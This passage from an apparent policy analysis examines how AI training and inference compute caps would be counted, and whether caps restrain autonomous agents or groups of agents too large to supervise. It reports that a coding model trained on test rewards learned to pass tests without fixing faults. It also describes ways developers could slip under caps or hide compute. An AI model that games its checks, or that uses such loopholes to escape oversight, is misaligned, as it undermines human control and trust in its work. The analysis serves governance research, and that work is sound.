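Under Aguirre's definition, the whole 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward the student, more than 400 times what its own training took. Erben and colleagues would count only 1.7 × 10^24, because they include a teacher's work for a particular student but not the teacher's earlier training. If the teacher wrote ordinary text for the student to learn from, they would leave out that work too, since other developers could reuse the text, leaving only the student's own training. The choice of method could decide whether the student was legal, because the lowest total is well within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and the other two are above it.

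The European Commission's approach is closer to Aguirre's. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the guidelines count the original model's compute toward the total for a distilled version. The AI Act's recitals also list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their own rule.

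Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total closes a loophole, but it has odd results near a cap. A teacher trained with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP would be legal under Aguirre's limit of 10^27. If making a student took another 2 × 10^25, the student's total would be 1.01 × 10^27, and it would be illegal despite being smaller and probably weaker than the teacher. Totals would also build up over generations. If a company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on each new model and trained it partly on data from the one before, the fifth model would reach the cap and the sixth would exceed it, although each run used only a fifth of the cap.

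This affects how to read companies' published figures, such as Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If any of those models learned from the outputs of larger ones, their totals under Aguirre's counting method would be higher, possibly much higher.

The rule about human judgment is unclear because Aguirre does not define a "significant" human change. Suppose a developer trains a hundred small variants of a model and a program picks the best. All hundred would seem to count, because a different result in any of the other 99 might have changed the choice and no human decision intervened. If an engineer looks at the same scores and makes the same choice, only the chosen variant counts. A company could therefore try to reduce its total by having someone approve each automated decision. This ambiguity matters more as a company hands more of its research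 over to AI.

Web text raises a similar problem because much of it now comes from AI models. A strict reading would add the training compute of each of those models to the total, unless a person had substantially edited the text. Erben and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text at all, let alone which model wrote it.

Aguirre's cap is also defined inconsistently. In the essay, the limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the compute that goes into an AI output, but in the appendixes it covers training. Suppose a company combined a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and a separately trained one of 5 × 10^26 that checked its answers. Each model would be within a limit on training, but their joint output would exceed a limit on total compute. Since developers often build agents out of several models, a law would have to specify which compute the cap covers.

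### Where the rules differ

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, offers a shorter set of rules in its *Issue Brief*. Aguirre considers them less precise than his own and thinks they leave out too much. The Forum, Erben and colleagues, and Aguirre all exclude versions of a model that people tried and discarded. Their rules differ on most other points, so a developer's total depends on which rules it follows.

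**Fine-tuning.** The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned that a developer could stop just below the threshold, then keep training and call it fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning would prevent this but would be impractical, because fine-tuning is widespread and usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

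Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. They reason that a model's loss varies randomly by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident it is real. Under a standard scaling law, that takes 14.4% more compute.

The calculation treats fine-tuning like more pretraining, but reasoning training can improve a model much more than the same amount of compute spent on pretraining. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%, partly because it also spends longer on each answer. If Epoch AI's guess is right, the 15% rule would have left out the extra training that contributed to this gain.

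The European Commission uses a higher figure to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

In reinforcement learning, most of the compute can go into the model's attempts at a task rather than into updating its weights afterwards. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so a count of the learning alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include both, because the games reflected how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program. A count based on hardware would include both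 anyway.

Modern language models often learn from a separate reward model that scores their attempts. Epoch AI points out that existing rules leave out the compute used to build reward models, although the quality of these models strongly affects what a language model learns. Under Aguirre's definition, that compute would count.

These omissions mattered less when the European Union drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then took 90 to 99% of total compute, according to Epoch AI. Around 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went to post-training. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave smaller items out of their detailed accounts if together they made up less than 20% of the total, although a regulator could ask for any of them. That allowance could cover most of the training that made R1 a reasoning model. The Forum allows a 5% margin for approximations.

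**Precision.** Chips can work with long, exact numbers or shorter, rougher ones, and halving their length typically doubles the speed. The Forum counts every operation equally, regardless of number length. Erben and colleagues support this approach with evidence that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. An inspector who estimates the operation count from hardware still has to know what length the developer used, or the estimate may be off by a factor of two or more.

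Some experimental models, such as BitNet, go further and replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to about 0.16 for a large model of this type. The training compute for a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B would then drop from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24. But they get the lower figure by comparing the energy the operations use rather than counting them. Under the Forum's rule, a simple addition counts as much as any other operation, so the reduction would be far smaller.

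**Recomputation.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Forum doesn't count the repeated work because it does not make the model any better. Recalculating everything adds one forward pass, which raises the total from about 6 FLOP per weight per token to about 8. Aguirre's definition seems to include this extra third, since an error in the repeated work would change the weights.

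**Sparse models.** In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Erben and colleagues count only the weights that are active for each token, which are the ones the chips process. A model with a trillion weights might use 50 billion at a time, so a regulator who counted all of them would overstate its compute twentyfold. Few people dispute this rule, but the regulator has to know the model's design to apply it.

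**Merged models.** Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and then combines them into one mixture of experts. If the developer trains the combination further, the Forum counts all the compute, which comes to at least 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre's definition gives the same result. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that joining existing models creates much new ability. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. But for models merged by averaging their weights, they add up the compute from each model's separate training and count any shared training once, so the total could depend on how the developer combined the models.

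### How much ambiguity is left

Aguirre claims that compute can be measured with "relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". This holds up well once a developer knows what to count, because the two methods of estimation then usually agree to within a factor of two. No one can measure intelligence or autonomy that closely. But good rules are hard to develop. The choice of rules can change a merged model's compute total tenfold and a distilled model's by a factor of 400, and MIRI accepts that counting still needs more precise definitions.

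Aguirre wants the American standards agency NIST, and later international bodies, to write a detailed technical standard. The standard could settle what counts, but a developer might still be unable to supply the numbers. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate training data for its model phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that producing the data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. To calculate Aguirre's total, Microsoft would also need GPT-4o's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that developers use in post-training, contains answers from 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute.

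Regulators could fill such gaps with default values. The European Commission already does this for companies that modify a model without knowing how much compute was used to train it. If the original model is in the Act's highest-risk class, these companies use a third of 10^25 FLOP in place of a third of the true figure. But too low a default would reward secrecy, and small developers would be discouraged from building on other people's models if it were too high.

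Errors also matter more for a cap than for the thresholds that these rules were written for. If a company's total is 8 × 10^26 FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10^27 by the other, and the law only requires extra reporting above 10^27, the regulator can ask for the report anyway. Under a cap at the same level, the choice of method would decide whether the model is legal. The law would have to name the method in advance or treat any total within the margin of error as over the limit. If that margin is a factor of 1.4, the second option would in effect lower a cap of 10^27 FLOP to about 7 × 10^26.

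## Does a training cap stop agents or only limit ability?

Even a perfect count of FLOP would not show how independently a model can act. How much a cap restrains agents depends on which stage of building an agent uses the compute.

### Where agency comes from

Pretraining teaches a model facts, programming languages and some ability to plan, but the model only continues whatever text it receives. To act, it needs a scaffold. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used programming scaffold that lets a model view files, edit code and run commands. The model writes a command in a fixed format, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model submits its work. A model that cannot reliably write commands in the right format fails as an agent, even if it is capable in other ways.

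Post-training teaches a model to work in such a loop. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate step-by-step recordings of a stronger model at work. The other is reinforcement learning, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues credit with unlocking agentic abilities in a pretrained model (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion weights to fix faults in real software. The model made eight attempts at each task. Each attempt received a reward of 1 or 0 from hidden tests, and the training program adjusted the weights to favour the attempts that did better than the others. Because the reward depended only on the test result, the model could use any method that passed, and it learned to pursue passing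 the tests, which does not always mean fixing the fault. Of the fixes that had passed the tests before this training, at least a quarter of those the researchers checked were wrong.

If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. So reinforcement learning can only build on abilities a model already has. Shen and colleagues note that a model improves slowly or not at all if it starts out too weak.

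### What each part costs

Pretraining takes most of the training compute. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth as much. Nvidia made its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B with about 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, less than 1% of what the original model took. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The Nvidia and Microsoft models needed less partly because they first learned from examples that other reasoning models had generated.

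Reasoning helps an agent plan, but acting in a loop is a separate skill. Shen and colleagues measured the cost of teaching that skill more directly. They asked a teacher model to make a vaguely described change to a randomly chosen piece of code, then write up the change as a request. The teacher then tried to make the same change again from the request alone. The researchers recorded both attempts and trained a student model, Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B, to imitate them.

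For $2,000, or 40 days on a single chip, this was enough to beat earlier agents whose makers had published all their code and data. If the chip was an H100 at 40% of full speed, the compute was:

40 × 86,400 s × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The researchers could match Devstral Small 2, one of the best open agents of its size, for $9,000. Their strongest model solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from public Python projects. Qwen 3-32B, which could already call tools before they started, solved 24.4%.

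The recordings worked about equally well whether or not the teacher's second attempt had matched its first. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a failed attempt shows the student how to interpret an instruction, navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit. The training seems to have taught a way of working more than correct answers, which may be why it took so little compute.

| Model | Stage | Compute (FLOP) |
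|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | pretraining | 3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning on top of V3 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | reinforcement learning | about 10^23 |
| SERA | imitating recorded agents | about 10^21 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | reinforcement learning | under 10^20 |

Reinforcement learning for agents can take little compute too. Each run by Zhang and colleagues took between 168 and 401 hours of chip time, which is at most a few times 10^21 FLOP on current hardware. A scaffold adds no training compute, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

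### Agents below the caps

If competence takes nearly all the compute, small models should be able to work as agents, though perhaps not very good ones. METR, a nonprofit research institute, measures how well models work as agents. It gives each model a scaffold and more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can run unattended for two hours. Unlike most real work, the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

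The table combines time horizons from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with estimates of training compute. All the horizons come from the first version of METR's tasks. The compute figure for DeepSeek-R1 is for the original model, but METR tested an updated version.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 minutes |
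| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 (a guess) | 41 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 (update) | 4 × 10^24 | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 45 minutes |

A training cap would not have sorted the models in this table by how well they act alone. GPT-4 took about four times as much training compute as gpt-oss-120b but has a ninth of its time horizon. Grok 4 took a hundred times as much as gpt-oss-120b, and its horizon is only 2.4 times as long. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* proposes a rule that would have made Grok 4's horizon 25 times as long. A commenter on the post points out that the rule depends on OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4,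 which came before companies trained models to reason by reinforcement learning.

The models near 10^24 FLOP do trail the frontier. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as autonomous as the best models of late 2024. In November 2025, the Chinese open model Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. The gap to 2026 models is larger. METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. The margin of error runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 16-hour estimate comes from a newer set of tasks, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the two sets generally agree within their margins of error.

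*How far behind are open models* (LessWrong, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking was the last Chinese model METR tested, so the newer open models have no published time horizon. They are clearly stronger. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best of them trailed the closed frontier by about four months in the first half of 2026. Some are also very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Training it would probably exceed a low cap by a wide margin.

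Small models are a better test. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from February 2026, activates only about 3 billion weights for each token. By the usual formula, pretraining it would take 10^24 FLOP only if it used about 55 trillion tokens, three and a half times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so it may well be below MIRI's cap. It scores 144.9 on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 139.6 for gpt-oss-120b and 144.9 for OpenAI's o4-mini on the same index. The index does not measure agency directly, but o4-mini, which has the same score as Qwen, has a METR horizon of 1 hour 19 minutes.

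*SWE-TRACE* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It turned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model of the same kind, into a coding agent that solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified. In the same scaffold, OpenAI's o3 solved 58.4%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from November 2025, solved 74.2%. Another of the paper's agents, built from a model with only 4 billion weights, solved 38.9%.

These scores overstate the small agents' general ability, because their makers trained them for this sort of task. The more general gpt-oss-120b solved only 26.0% in the same scaffold, although METR put its time horizon at 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which stricter checks rejected a fifth of the solutions that had passed the test. Even so, a model probably below the strictest proposed cap can do a professional task over many steps, nearly as well as a recent frontier model.

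### Is a limit on ability enough?

None of this is a serious problem for Aguirre's proposal, because his safe harbours already cover weak agents, such as a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but limited in ability. If a cap limits intelligence, the agents below it are weak, and a society could manage them as it manages other imperfect software.

A cap would plausibly limit agents' ability, at least for a time. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, argues that using tools well depends on planning, reasoning and staying coherent over long tasks. Small models are worse at some of this even after learning from a strong one. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition and the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026)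 concludes that companies with a tenth of the leading companies' compute can come close to the frontier, partly by learning from the leaders' models, but probably cannot reach it.

The best agents may also come to need more compute for the reinforcement learning that trains them to act as agents. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of companies' compute. A cap on total training compute would then restrict reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

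The low cost of agency is also an argument for a cap. Someone who has the weights of a very capable chatbot could try to turn it into a very capable agent for a few thousand dollars, so a large passive model may not stay passive. Making the model competent is the expensive part, and a cap on competence limits both the chatbot and any agent made from it.

The case against using a cap to keep tools and forbid agents is that it treats both alike. Aguirre's safe harbours cover passive systems, but his cap makes no exception for them. A passive model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP that answers scientific questions one at a time would be illegal. A system trained with half as much compute that runs a company's computers unsupervised could be legal if its developer met the other rules.

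Agents trained below a cap may also be capable enough to cause some of the harms it is meant to prevent. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a cap of 10^27 would still allow agents that can do days of a professional's work. Companies could also run many copies of a modest agent at once. That may be acceptable if the cap is only meant to prevent superintelligence, but Aguirre also wants to prevent AI from replacing people wholesale, and an agent of middling ability that costs little to run might be enough to replace them.

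The case for a cap depends largely on whether anyone can keep a strong model from being used as an agent. If the weights are public, nobody can, and the case is strong. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse to train the model as an agent, and a regulator can check that it has. Customers could still connect the model to their own scaffold, but the company could watch for long chains of automated requests and cut them off. A cap that exempted closed models under inspection would block fewer useful tools, but it would require the judgments about autonomy that a cap is supposed to avoid.

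Aguirre calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool" and accepts that it would have to be quite low to prevent AGI. To prevent agents in general, it would probably have to be much lower. A model with 4 billion weights, like the smaller one in *SWE-TRACE*, would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B. A cap that excluded it would have to be around 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's and a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's. Every model in the table of time horizons used at least thirty times that much compute, including GPT-4, which few people would call an agent.

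### A separate limit on post-training

The step that makes a model an agent comes mostly after pretraining, so a legislator might try to limit only that step. The ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement comes closest to this, though it has a different purpose. Scher and colleagues count any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. A limit could keep people from improving those models much, even though nobody could stop their use.

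MIRI's proposed limit would have blocked some of the training that made reasoning models strong. R1's reinforcement learning used about six times the limit. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's was at or slightly above it, with Epoch AI's more detailed calculation putting it above, at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has said that it trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, which Epoch AI interprets as referring to reasoning training. If o1's reasoning training used about as much compute as R1's, o3's would have used about 60 times the limit.

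Turning an existing model into an agent takes far less compute than MIRI's limit allows. The $2,000 version of SERA used about 1.4% of the limit if the chips were H100s. The $9,000 version would have used at most 16%, assuming the same price per day and chips running at full speed. Training a model to imitate another model's output can also replace much of the compute-heavy reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the limit.

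Fine-tuning alone has made some models much better coding agents. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. An older agent, also made by supervised fine-tuning of the same model and tested in the same scaffold, had solved 20.6%. Since the underlying model was the same size, the gain came from better training examples and methods, which a limit on FLOP would not directly restrict.

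The smallest of these projects might escape inspectors' notice, because they fall below MIRI's monitoring thresholds. Sixteen H100s, the most an operator could keep unmonitored, could do SERA's 40 days of work in two and a half days. A limit would have to be about 10^21 FLOP to cover such a project, and below 10^20 to cover Phi-4-reasoning as well. A single H100 at full speed performs 10^20 FLOP in 28 hours, so enforcing that lower limit would mean supervising individual chips.

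Counting the teacher's compute, as Aguirre's accounting does, would raise the figures. If a law also counted the teacher's original training toward the student's post-training, SERA's total would probably far exceed 10^23 FLOP. But the rule would be hard to apply to recordings that are already public, and Shen and colleagues alone released 200,000.

The draft also leaves ways around the limit. It bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP but does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together toward that cap. Its definition of pretraining for a new model includes reinforcement learning done before the model is adapted to a particular task or field, so a developer might train the model to act in many kinds of environment from the start and count that training against the larger pretraining allowance of 10^24 FLOP.

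The post-training limit would do more to stop agents from getting better than to stop people from making them. A model trained to imitate another rarely does much better than the original, and Shen and colleagues think that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve further once there is no stronger model to imitate. Under MIRI's agreement, developers would need little compute to train new models to imitate the best existing agents, but going well beyond those agents might take more post-training than the limit allows. How agentic AI could become under the agreement would then depend mostly on how good agents were when it took effect.

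A rule about the kind of training would target agency more directly than any limit on FLOP. Scher and colleagues already want inspectors to see the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Their list of approved methods, meant to keep out new algorithms, could also exclude training on recordings of agents at work and rewards for finishing long tasks. Inspectors would have to decide which examples count, since a record of someone debugging a program can teach a passive assistant as well as an agent. They would also miss any run below 10^22 FLOP, including those that produce the agents that take the least compute to train.

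## Caps on how fast AI systems may run

A training cap does not limit how people use the models it permits. A company may run as many copies of a legal model as its chips can handle, at any speed. Aguirre therefore adds a rate cap, a limit on how fast AI systems may run, which would be new in law. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime with a training-compute threshold places duties on training and none on inference.

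Aguirre defines the rate for a series of outputs as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one. If a chatbot uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer and takes ten seconds, its rate is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The model's training is part of the compute behind every answer, but it normally drops out of the rate because the rate counts only the compute added from one output to the next.

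The purpose is to keep AI from operating too quickly for people to control. Aguirre warns that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and form groups much larger and more effective than any human organisation. A supervisor could lose track because one system thinks too fast or because too many are at work. A limit in FLOP/s covers both in principle, since for a language model:

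FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens per second per agent × number of agents

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, suggests several ways to enforce the limit through the chips. With metered licences, a "governor" (by default the company that sold the chips) permits a certain amount of inference, after which the user needs new permission. If each licence covers only a little inference, the governor can turn a model off by withholding the next licence. The governor could also set a maximum speed for a model. A third method gives each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits how much hardware can work together.

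### How many agents fit under the cap

Suppose a model has 10^11 active weights. It needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an agent that writes 100 tokens a second uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Under Aguirre's cap, a company could run:

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^13 FLOP/s) = 5 million agents

The table repeats the sum for the other limits and for a model with ten times as many active weights.

| Limit | FLOP/s | Agents, 10^11 active weights | Agents, 10^12 active weights |
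|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's largest unmonitored cluster (16 H100s) | 1.6 × 10^16 | 800 | 80 |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10^17 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^18 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10^19 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 | 5 million | 500,000 |

These are upper estimates because they count only the tokens an agent writes. Agents also read files, web pages and messages, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. An agent that reads ten new tokens for each one it writes therefore uses about eleven times as much compute as the writing alone. Attention over long texts adds further compute.

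The figures also assume that the chips run at full speed, but chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10% of full speed, 16 H100s could run 80 of the smaller agents instead of 800. A legal cap on the operations chips actually perform would still allow five million agents, while a cap on their peak speed would allow 500,000.

Memory can be a tighter limit than speed on small clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, by Scher and colleagues' figures. A model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so its owner would have to store it at 8 bits per weight to run it there.

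Aguirre's own rough estimate is that one copy of GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed, so his cap would allow only 10,000 to 100,000 copies. His estimate is probably so much higher because a large model needs several chips just to hold its weights, even with a single user. The same chips can serve many more users with few additional resources.

The cap also needs a rule about numerical precision. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 is only two or three times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the second figure must assume shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their hardware limit by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. If a rate cap did the same, an operation on 4-bit numbers would count as a quarter of one on 16-bit numbers, so the cap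 would allow four times as many agents running at 4 bits as at 16 bits.

Even with these corrections, the cap would not restrict how fast a single agent thinks. At 100 tokens a second, an agent writes about 75 words a second, nearly twenty times as fast as most people read. The cap would let an agent with 10^11 active weights write 500 million tokens a second, far more than any existing hardware can produce.

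Holding that agent to human reading speed would require a limit of about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what one H100 can do. A model with a hundredth of the weights could still run a hundred times as fast under the same limit. A limit in tokens per second would more directly address the worry that people cannot keep up with an agent.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

A real case shows how much a large team of agents can do below the cap. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens.

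1.3 × 10^11 tokens ÷ 316,800 seconds ≈ 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 per agent

410,000 × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

That rate is less than a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but with 10^12 active weights the rate would be about 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, still less than a hundredth of the cap. If the agents at that size also read ten tokens for each one they wrote, the rate would be about 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just below the level at which the stricter ban in *A Narrow Path* applies. These figures are averages, so the rate would have been higher in the busiest hours.

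Nobody could have read all the agents' output as it appeared. They sent 2.7 million messages, at eight or nine a second. A person reading 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,400 years to read it all. People directed the work at a higher level. OpenAI's researchers moved agents onto Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from one group to another. It is debatable whether that was adequate oversight, but a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would not have changed it.

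OpenAI reports that a smaller group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Two H100s at full speed could run 100 agents at 100 tokens a second each if the agents had 10^11 active weights. With 10^12 active weights, they would need 20 H100s.

Money limits such projects well before the cap does. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the millions of dollars. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, a model with 10^12 active weights running at the cap would produce about $9 million worth of text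 an hour.

The cap therefore restricts only operations on the scale of 100,000 H100s or more. Individual agents can still run as fast as hardware allows, and so can teams of tens of thousands of agents. This partly fits Aguirre's aim of a backstop, since a company that used several of the largest data centres to design better AI would exceed the cap.

But a runaway might be possible even under Aguirre's cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their agreement would restrict. The cap allows a company to run between 500,000 and five million agents. If each agent were as good as one of those researchers, the company could legally multiply the world's research workforce many times. Limiting the company to 10,000 agents at 100 tokens a second would require a cap of 2 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is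 50 to 500 times lower than Aguirre's.

### What counts as one system

All this assumes that the law adds up the compute of agents working together. Aguirre is inconsistent about what the cap covers. Keep the Future Human describes a limit on an AI system made of connected neural networks and other software. His risk tiers apply the cap to "any model", while his definition measures a series of outputs. For a model running steadily, he says the rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. The table shows how much the choice of what to measure matters.

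| What counts as one system | FLOP/s, 10^11 active weights | FLOP/s, 10^12 active weights |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writing 100 tokens a second | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| The Navier–Stokes team | 8 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^17 |
| A service answering a million users at once | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Colossus 2 at full speed | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

If every stream of output counts as a separate system, the cap has no practical effect. A company could run a hundred million agents, each hundreds of thousands of times below the limit.

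Counting a coordinated team as one system fits Aguirre's definition best, because agents that read one another's messages share a causal graph. The Navier–Stokes agents would then count as one system. The groups OpenAI had working on other problems might belong to that system too, because ideas passed between the groups.

However, significant human changes cut the graph off, so OpenAI's staff might have split one large system into several small ones by rewriting the messages between groups, without slowing the work.

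Applied literally, the definition also gives a misleading rate when a model changes during a run. OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. The extra training would count toward the compute behind the next output but not the previous one. If the training took 10^24 FLOP and the outputs came ten seconds apart, the rate would be 10^23 FLOP/s, a thousand times the cap. A law would have to exclude training from the rate and specify the measurement period, because a team that publishes one proof after 88 hours could average out any number of bursts over that time.

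A rule for a company's whole service would be easier to apply, because the company knows how much it computes. But it would penalise popular services. In the table, a chatbot with 10^12 active weights and a million simultaneous users runs at twice the cap, even though no conversation affects any other. The company could comply by splitting itself in two. A customer could also build a large team of agents from several companies' services while each company stayed under its limit.

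A limit on data centres is the easiest to check, since an inspector only has to count chips. Colossus 2 has about fifteen times the computing speed the cap allows. To comply, its owner could leave most of it idle or divide it into at least fifteen sections that cannot connect to each other.

Such a division would obstruct a large training run, because its chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data. It would be much less of an obstacle to agents that communicate in text. If every message in the Navier–Stokes run had been 10,000 characters long, the traffic would have averaged about 85 kilobytes a second, which a home internet connection can carry. Scher and colleagues, whose limit applies to clusters, count machines as connected if they share more than 25 gigabits a second, tens of thousands of times the traffic in that example. They also count machines networked to work together on a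 task. This would cover a team of agents, but an inspector would then need to know what the machines were doing.

The right cap depends on whether it applies to a data centre or a coordinated team. A cap of 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s might be reasonable for a team, but a data centre under the same cap could run only 200 H100s. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would not affect most data centres and is far too high to restrict a team like OpenAI's. A cap meant to keep groups of agents small enough to supervise would have to apply to the group, and a regulator would need to see which agents communicate.

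### Speed, number and total output

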